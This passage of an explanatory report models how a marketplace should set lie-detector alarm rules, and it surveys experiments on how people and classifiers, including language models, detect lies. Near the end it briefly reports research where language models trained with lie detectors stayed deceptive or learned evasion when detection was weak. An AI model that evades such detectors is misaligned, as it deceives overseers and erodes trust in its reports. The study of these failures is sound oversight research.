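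Users see the tag and then comment on the post. The more likely they think the post is to be authentic, the more likely they are to comment positively. They then pass the post on to friends, who also comment. Yang, Li and Zhu show that the fraction of positive comments eventually settles at the probability users assign to the post being authentic. The writer wants this fraction to be high because it is his reputation.

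In the notation used here, with a "fake" tag as the alarm, an authentic post improves the writer's expected reputation, compared with a fake one, by

(TPR − FPR) × (belief after a "real" tag − belief after a "fake" tag)

Both factors are largest under transparent tagging, the rule (1, 0), because any other rule makes the tags depend less on the truth and makes users respond less to them. Transparent tagging therefore gives writers the strongest incentive to post authentically. Since the network benefits from both authentic posts and accurate beliefs, this rule is best even when the detector makes mistakes.

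The detector's mistakes still greatly reduce the share of posts that are authentic. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the detector misjudges 5% of posts of each kind, and writers make enough effort that 66% of their posts are authentic. If it misses 15% of fake posts and flags 20% of authentic ones, that share falls to 34%. With the marketplace's classifier and the same cost of effort, it would be about 39%. If the network tagged only half of the posts that the classifier judged fake, as under (0.5, 0), writers would make no effort.

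In the jacket market, the transparent rule (1, 0) is not always best. With the weaker classifier (h = 0.6) and k = 0.3, it gives buyers no gain. Adding alarms after slightly more than a quarter of the "truth" outputs deters most lies and gives buyers a gain of 80.

The difference comes from how people respond to an alarm. A buyer either buys the jacket or doesn't, so a weak warning stops the sale as completely as a strong one if it leaves her with enough doubt. The designer can therefore add false alarms without reducing what a liar loses when he is flagged. Users of the social network adjust their comments in proportion to their beliefs, so when the network adds false alarms, each "fake" tag draws milder comments and the penalty for a fake post shrinks.

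The social network could also end up with no authentic posts under any policy. If users believe that every post is fake, a tag can't change their minds, so writers have no reason to make an effort and the users turn out to be right. Yang, Li and Zhu assume that when several outcomes are possible, the one best for the network occurs. That assumption might not hold if users have already stopped trusting the network.

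### Rules that reward the wrong people

Sellers in the jacket game can't change their jackets, only what they say about them. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, let people change the underlying fact. Each person either complies with some standard, at a private cost, or doesn't. An algorithm sees a noisy score and decides whom to reward. If r is now the value of the reward, a person complies when

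cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

Penn and Patty define a true positive as a reward for someone who complies, while this report defines it as an alarm about someone who doesn't. The gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is the same under both definitions.

They prove that the best rule always uses a single threshold on the score, whatever weights the designer puts on the four combinations of behaviour and decision. Surprisingly, she may want to reward the people below the threshold, who look least likely to have complied, even when her only goal is to classify as many people correctly as possible.

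For example, suppose that sellers in a marketplace decide whether to make their jackets waterproof. For 30% of them, pride in good work is worth more than the extra cost by 5% of the value of escaping a warning. The other 70% would never make a waterproof jacket. All the sellers claim that their jackets are waterproof. If the marketplace follows its classifier, the proud sellers make waterproof jackets and the detector classifies 83% of all sellers correctly.

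Now suppose the detector warns after every "truth" output and after only 92% of "lie" outputs. A seller of a good jacket gets a warning 99.2% of the time, and a seller of a leaky one 93.6% of the time. This difference of 5.6 percentage points is just enough to outweigh the proud sellers' satisfaction, so they make leaky jackets too. Every jacket now leaks, so every warning is correct, and the detector's accuracy rises to 93.6%. The detector has improved by the measure the designer chose, even though buyers can no longer get a dry jacket.

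This rule is far from the efficient frontier, whereas Yang, Yao and Zhou find that the designer always stays on it. Penn and Patty's designer leaves it because she is rewarded for accuracy and can make people easier to classify by getting them all to behave the same way. Penn and Patty also identify objectives for the designer that rule out such perverse thresholds, including one that sets a minimum for precision. For a marketplace, the simplest protection may be to judge the detector by how much buyers gain from it.

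Thresholds can also fail if people can cheat. Penn and Patty add cheating as a third option, which partly imitates compliance but takes less effort. For a broad class of scores, the best rule then has either one cutoff or two. With two, the designer rewards only people with middling scores, or everyone except them. For example, if sellers who stage their photographs mostly get middling scores, the marketplace might issue warnings only for scores in that range. The earlier advice to rank outputs by likelihood ratio and start from the top relied on the ratios being fixed, but here they depend on the rule.

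*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) also studies people who can pay to distort what a test measures. A receiver uses the result to approve or reject them. Her best test sets a stricter standard than the one she cares about, and some acceptable people have to falsify their results to meet it. It also gives some unacceptable people a chance of approval, so they have less to gain from falsifying. Similarly, if the marketplace in the jacket game could find some buyers for jackets honestly described as leaky, fewer low types would want to lie.

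### Raising the cost of a lie

The marketplace might also try to change k, for example by fining sellers whose claims turn out to be false. This makes lies easier to deter. But with the usual classifier and the rule (1, 0), buyers in the jacket game gain nothing more once k is above 0.2, because the formula for their gain doesn't contain k.

Very high penalties can even do harm when the official wording is a poor measure of what people want to know. In *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), a sender is penalized separately for departing from the literal truth and for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. The literal truth contains some noise. For instance, a jacket's official rating might come from a laboratory test that is only loosely related to how dry the jacket keeps a hiker, and the seller knows more than the rating shows.

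A high lying cost makes the seller report the official rating faithfully, including its errors. He exaggerates less, but buyers learn less about the jacket. A high deception cost makes him correct for the rating's errors, so his reports are more informative, but he also exaggerates more. Buyers expect the exaggeration and subtract it, so it doesn't fool them.

Bertomeu and Cheynel then ask which penalties make the seller reveal everything he knows at the lowest cost to himself. The answer is a very high deception cost together with a moderate lying cost. As the deception cost grows without limit, the seller's expected loss approaches

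λ²/(2c) + cσ²/2

Here c is the lying cost, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the official language, and λ is the weight that a fully informed receiver would put on what the seller knows. A higher c reduces the first term, which is the loss from predictable exaggeration, but increases the second, which is the loss from penalties for correcting the official rating. The total is lowest at c = λ/σ. If λ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4, the best c is 2 and the seller loses 0.32. Halving or doubling c raises his loss to 0.4.

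The jacket game has no such optimum because its claims are either true or false, and honest sellers never need to say anything literally false. A marketplace that replaced the box marked "waterproof" with a detailed rating system would be closer to Bertomeu and Cheynel's setting.

### Keeping to the rule

So far, the designer in the jacket game has been able to set the alarm rule in advance and keep to it. But once sellers have adapted to the rule, she may want to change it.

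Under (1, 0), the marketplace receives about 338 claims, of which 38 are lies, and sells 285 jackets. It issues 60 warnings, half of them about honest sellers. If it stopped issuing warnings without telling buyers, they would take the lack of a warning as good news and buy all 338 jackets. Their gain would still be 131, since about half of the additional jackets would be waterproof. A marketplace that takes a commission on each sale would prefer this.

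This wouldn't last, because sellers would notice that lies no longer failed, and soon all 700 low types would lie. Buyers who still trusted the absence of an alarm would lose 200 in total. Once they realized this, the market would return to its state without a detector, with 180 sales and no gain for buyers.

If everyone expects the marketplace to do whatever suits it at the time, the outcome may be only slightly worse than with commitment. Suppose the marketplace cares about buyers but also earns a commission equal to a fifth of what a buyer loses on a leaky jacket. It will then warn buyers only if at least 60% of the claims with a "lie" output are lies. In one equilibrium, 8% of low types lie, just enough to keep the marketplace willing to warn, compared with 5% under commitment. The marketplace warns after 87.5% of "lie" outputs.

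*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) analyses a receiver who hears a claim and then decides whether to pay for an inspection. In the equilibrium best for her, senders in the highest range of states make precise, truthful claims, those in the lowest range imitate them, and she inspects these claims at random. Some lies have to remain here too, because she wouldn't pay to inspect claims she knew were true.

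Commitment matters much more if the best rule includes alarms after "truth" outputs. With the weaker classifier and k = 0.3, these alarms raise the TPR above 0.7 and give buyers a gain of 80. But only 17% of the claims with a "truth" output are lies, so each of these alarms is much more likely to make a buyer miss a good jacket than to save her from a bad one. A designer who cares only about buyers would want to drop them, because the gain would at first rise to 107. But the TPR would then be 0.6, so lying would become profitable again and the gain would fall to zero. The designer therefore has to keep issuing alarms that she knows are probably wrong, because they discourage future lies.

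Penn and Patty likewise note that the designer in their model can often get better outcomes by committing publicly to an algorithm before people choose how to behave.

### Publishing and auditing the rule

Publishing the alarm rule would help sellers respond to it sooner. If the marketplace raised its TPR from 0.6 to 0.8 without telling anyone, low types would keep lying until enough of their lies had failed, and buyers would have to learn from experience what a warning meant. But publication alone doesn't commit the marketplace to the rule, because a marketplace that gains by secretly dropping its warnings also gains by announcing that it still issues them.

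An independent auditor could make the announcement credible by comparing the classifier's outputs with the warnings that buyers saw. This is easy for the rule (1, 0), where a single "lie" output without a warning proves that the marketplace broke its promise. Auditing a randomised rule is much harder, because the marketplace can attribute any missing warning to chance. An auditor would need more than 4,000 "lie" outputs to distinguish an a_L of 0.87 from one of 0.88 with reasonable confidence, even though lying in the jacket game falls sharply between those values. This is another reason to prefer (1, 0) to a randomised rule that does equally well in theory.

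The auditor would also need to check the classifier. She can determine a_L and a_T from the outputs and warnings, but she can estimate h and f only by testing jackets. She would have to test some that received no warning, because the missed lies are among them.

Yang, Li and Zhu assume that everyone knows the detector's error rates, partly because transparency policies may increasingly require platforms to disclose them. They acknowledge that a platform might prefer to hide its false alarms to protect its reputation or keep users active, but they leave that case to future work.

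The marketplace can publish error rates and alarm probabilities without explaining how the classifier detects lies. Sellers need the rates to see that lying is unprofitable. If they also knew which words and photographs led to a "lie" output, they could change their listings to avoid it, and the published hit rate would soon be out of date.

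## Whether readers and classifiers behave as the models assume

Publishing the error rates helps only if the numbers are right and buyers draw sensible conclusions from them. The jacket game assumes both. Its buyers know h and f, weigh a warning by its likelihood ratio, and find a claim more credible when it has no warning. The two rates also never change. Experiments with people and classifiers give reasons to doubt all these assumptions.

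### People who see a classifier's verdict

In an early experiment, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. A writer could earn £2 if a later reader believed the false one. The researchers used the 1,536 statements that passed a quality check to train and test a text classifier, which got 66.86% right. It labelled 81% of lies correctly but only 53% of truths, so h was 0.81 and f was 0.47. The likelihood ratio of its "lie" output was therefore only 1.7, compared with 8 for the marketplace's classifier.

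Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether to call it a lie, with a £0.50 bonus for being right. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers divided the judges at random into four groups of 510.

| What the judges could see | Accused the writer | Accused after a "lie" label | Accused after a "truth" label | Judged correctly |
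|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | – | – | 46% |
| The label, shown to everyone | 30% | 40% | 13% | 56% |
| The label, for £0.05 | 32% | 85% of those who paid | 6% of those who paid | 51% |
| An offer of the label, then a refund | 23% | – | – | 48% |

About 31% of the judges who could buy the label did so. The study used the refund group to test whether people who want a label are more suspicious to begin with. In that group, 28% of those who asked for the label made an accusation, compared with 21% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance.

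A judge who knew the classifier's error rates and cared only about her bonus would have accused after every "lie" label and never after a "truth" label, since 63% of the statements labeled "lie" were lies, compared with about 27% of those labeled "truth". The actual judges had to guess how reliable the classifier was, and most of those who saw a "lie" label without asking for it made no accusation.

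The labels still helped more than the overall figures suggest. The reported accuracy of the accusations implies that judges without a label accused about 16% of liars and 23% of honest writers. When everyone saw the label, they accused about 37% of liars and 24% of honest writers. So nearly all the extra accusations were correct, even though the classifier mislabelled almost half the true statements.

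In the jacket game, a lie fails only if the classifier catches it and the buyer heeds the warning. With a TPR of 0.8 and k at 0.3, lying stays profitable unless at least 87.5% of buyers heed warnings. The 40% rate at which people acted on an unrequested "lie" label is far below that threshold, and even the 85% rate among paying judges is slightly below it. A marketplace that put its warnings behind a link might do worse still. If 31% of buyers clicked and 85% of those heeded the warning, only about 21% of lies would fail with the same classifier.

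However, these percentages are probably too low for a real marketplace. A judge's accusation could cost a stranger money, while a wrong answer cost the judge only 50p. A buyer can pass over a jacket without accusing anyone, and she is the one who gets wet if she ignores a correct warning.

People may resist accusations even when they know that the classifier is accurate. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people statements about events such as car accidents and surgery, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI system. The researchers told about half the participants that the system was right 89% of the time, and the rest that it was right 54% of the time. Participants rated each statement on the same 100-point scale as the system. On average, their ratings were 19 points closer to the truthful end than the system's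 when its verdict was "deceptive", but only 5 points closer to the deceptive end when its verdict was "truthful".

Participants who saw the accurate system's verdicts were also worse at telling lies from truths than the system alone. Loconte and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The system scored 0.90, and the participants scored 0.76.

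People departed furthest from the most confident accusations. This may be partly because a confident verdict is near one end of the scale, so averaging it with one's own opinion moves it a long way. But the scale can't explain why people departed so much further from accusations than from reassurances. A marketplace that shows buyers a separate "strong lie" warning therefore shouldn't assume that they will change their beliefs as much as its likelihood ratio of 25 warrants.

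### When the warning appears

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, found that people use a warning more if they see it early. They used video clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants choose whether to split a prize or try to steal it. The contestants talk first, and almost all say they will split, but 46% choose to steal. An algorithm that used their faces, voices and words, along with facts such as their age and the size of the prize, predicted 65.6% of the choices correctly, compared with 53.5% for people who watched the clips.

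In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that each contestant would steal. A control group of 204 saw no flags, 202 people saw flags before the clips, and 191 saw them afterwards. The researchers flagged four clips for each person in the last two groups, marking two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely. Three of the four flags were correct, but the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the algorithm was.

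| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct guesses, all clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

Early flags moved people's estimates about as far as they should have. In new clips, 64% of the contestants the algorithm rated very likely to steal stole, compared with 21% of those it rated very unlikely to steal. People who saw the flags early gave similar average estimates, 65% and 27%. Those who saw the flags late adjusted their estimates too little.

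Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, since people who have already formed a view tend to defend it. In the early group, 71% reported trusting the algorithm or combining it with their own view, compared with 35% in the late group. But some of the early group's overall advantage was probably luck, because its members were also three percentage points more accurate on clips without a flag.

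The marketplace should therefore put its warning at the top of a listing, above the photographs, rather than at checkout. If fewer buyers heed a late warning, more lies succeed, as they would if the detector had a lower TPR.

Neither experiment shows much about how people interpret the absence of an alarm. In the game-show experiment, flags could mark a contestant as honest or dishonest, so a clip without a flag was not clearly reassuring. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, judges saw an explicit "truth" label, which reduced accusations from 19% to 13%. A buyer who sees no label may not realise that its absence is informative.

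Neither experiment tests a randomised alarm rule. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the classifier's labels unchanged. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had eight clips with extreme predictions and flagged only four of them for each participant, so that they could compare the same clip with and without a flag. But the participants didn't know that the other four had also qualified for a flag. Under the rule (0.5, 0), by contrast, a buyer has to work out what a missing warning means when a coin flip may have removed it.

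### If buyers misread the signals

The jacket game can show which of these mistakes matter. The table compares the weak rule (0.5, 0) with the rule (1, 0), using the same values as before (m = 0.3, r = 0.5, k = 0.3, h = 0.8, f = 0.1). Sellers respond to buyers' actual behavior, and the gains are totals per 1,000 sellers.

| How buyers respond | Low types who lie, (0.5, 0) | Buyers' gain, (0.5, 0) | Low types who lie, (1, 0) | Buyers' gain, (1, 0) |
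|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 68% | 0 | 5% | 131 |
| They draw no conclusion from silence | 43% | 26 | 5% | 131 |
| They take silence as proof of honesty | 100% | −68 | 5% | 131 |
| They take a warning as proof of a lie | 68% | 0 | 0% | 135 |
| 60% of them buy whatever the signal | 100% | −120 | 100% | −94 |

Buyers who draw no conclusion from silence are better off under the weak rule than the model's buyers are. Silence doesn't make a claim more persuasive to them, so lying stays at 43%, the same as without a detector. Buyers who take silence as proof of honesty are much worse off. All the low types lie, 60% of the lies get through, and these buyers would do better with no detector.

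Under (1, 0), buyers' mistakes about what silence means do no harm, because lies are rare enough that buyers should accept every claim that carries no warning. This is another reason to avoid a weak detector when the designer doesn't know how buyers interpret silence.

Buyers even benefit slightly from trusting warnings too much, because no low type finds it worthwhile to lie if a warning always prevents a sale. But honest sellers lose every sale on which the detector raises a false alarm. This happens to 30 of the 300 honest sellers under (1, 0) and to 165 under (1, 0.5). So if buyers over-trust warnings, the designer has more reason to keep the FPR low.

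The last row, the most worrying, assumes that 60% of buyers ignore warnings, roughly the share of von Schenk and colleagues' judges who made no accusation after an unrequested "lie" label. No alarm rule can then deter lying when k is 0.3, because even a detector that flagged every lie would stop only 40% of the sales. The marketplace would itself have to act on the classifier's output, for example by holding back a listing until someone has tested the jacket.

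### Error rates that change with the setting

Classifiers can also behave differently across settings. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which a language model judged whether people in recordings were lying. The researchers gave the model different personas, producing more than 19,000 simulated judges. In one of the experiments, the judges were right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news article about the work.

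That makes h 0.858 and f 0.805. The hit rate is higher than the marketplace classifier's, but the likelihood ratio of a "lie" output is only 1.07, so buyers can learn almost nothing about a classifier's usefulness from an advertised hit rate alone. If 10% of claims were lies, a warning would raise a buyer's estimate of the probability of a lie to 10.6%. In the jacket game, 40% of low types would lie under the rule (1, 0), hardly fewer than with no detector.

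The same model had the opposite bias when it judged what people said about their friends. It called 71.7% of those statements true and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. If half of the statements were lies, then h was about 0.36 and f about 0.21. In another set of interviews, with a realistic and therefore low share of lies, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. When most statements are true, accuracy depends mainly on f, so the model must have labelled most true statements as lies.

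Markowitz and Levine used gemini-1.5-flash, which is now an old model, so their exact figures may not apply to current ones. But other studies also find that a language model's bias is easy to change. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, an earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock, language models classified between 67% and 99% of statements as true, depending on the prompt. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), researchers gave language models different psychological theories of deception. The share of statements classified as true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%, although accuracy varied only between 50.9% and 58.8%.

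An engineer who rewrites the prompt could therefore change h and f by tens of percentage points without noticing much change in accuracy. The TPR and FPR would then change even though the alarm rule stayed the same. If the marketplace's classifier is a language model, the designer should measure both rates again after every change to the prompt or the model.

Purpose-built classifiers do better than this, but they may not be as good as the marketplace's. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 3,653 text classifiers and reports an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than simpler methods. An accuracy of 74.4% gives an h − f of about 0.49, compared with 0.7 for the marketplace's classifier. If the average classifier made both errors equally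 often, h would be 0.744 and f would be 0.256. In the jacket game, this classifier would still deter most lies under (1, 0), but only just, and 15% of low types would lie.

Even the average may be too favourable. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. A quarter of the reports used a group of datasets in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A classifier trained on those data can score well by recognising the crowd workers' writing, which would help little with a seller who writes all his own listings.

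Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers on a separate dataset. Accuracy in those tests was lower by up to 4.7 percentage points on average, and earlier studies found that it could fall to chance when a classifier trained on one kind of lie was tested on another. Lie detectors for language models have a similar problem. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for one family of models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies in a dataset they weren't trained on.

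### What an error in f or h does

A drop of 4.7 points in accuracy could nearly double the marketplace's f, from 0.1 to about 0.19. Accuracy on a balanced dataset is the average of h and 1 − f, so f would rise by 9.4 points if the whole drop came from true statements.

Suppose that f is really 0.2. The rule (1, 0) then has an FPR of 0.2, twice what the designer planned. Of 1,000 claims that include 100 lies, 180 honest ones get a warning instead of 90, and the share of warnings that are correct drops from 47% to 31%. A marketplace that chose the rule (0.5, 0) to keep its promise to flag at most 5% of true claims would flag 10%.

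In the jacket game, as in the earlier comparison, doubling the FPR, f, from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the lying rate from about 0.05 to 0.11 and reduces buyers' gain by about a seventh, but only once buyers learn that f is higher than they thought. The larger f doesn't change a liar's chance of getting a warning, and buyers who still believe that f is 0.1 treat warnings as before. Lying increases when buyers realize that more of the warnings are false and start to discount them.

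An error in h can do much more damage. If h is 0.65 instead of 0.8, the TPR under (1, 0) falls below the 0.7 needed for deterrence. Every low type then lies, and the buyers' gain drops from 131 to about 13. Something similar can happen when a detector helps to train a language model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that models became honest when the detector's TPR was high enough but could otherwise stay deceptive.

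The designer can protect against an error in her estimate of h by adding a few alarms after "truth" outputs. Under the rule (1, 0.15), buyers gain about 108 if h is 0.8, as she estimated, and about 100 if it is 0.65. Compared with (1, 0), that is 24 less in the first case and 87 more in the second. The added alarms are worthwhile if she thinks there is more than about a one in five chance that h is really 0.65. The earlier argument for (1, 0) therefore depends on how well she has measured the classifier.

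The more dangerous error, the one in h, is also harder to find. The marketplace needs about 85 true claims to tell an f of 0.1 from one of 0.2 with reasonable confidence. Most claims are true under (1, 0), so soaking about 100 randomly chosen jackets would be enough. It needs about 60 lies to tell an h of 0.8 from one of 0.65, but only 11% of claims are lies when deterrence works, so it would have to soak more than 500 jackets.

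The detector may also encounter lies that differ from those in its training data. Von Schenk and colleagues asked every writer for a lie, partly so that their data wouldn't overrepresent people who choose to lie. In a marketplace, the sellers who keep lying after the warnings begin are likely to be those best at avoiding them, so h is likely to be lower after launch than in testing.
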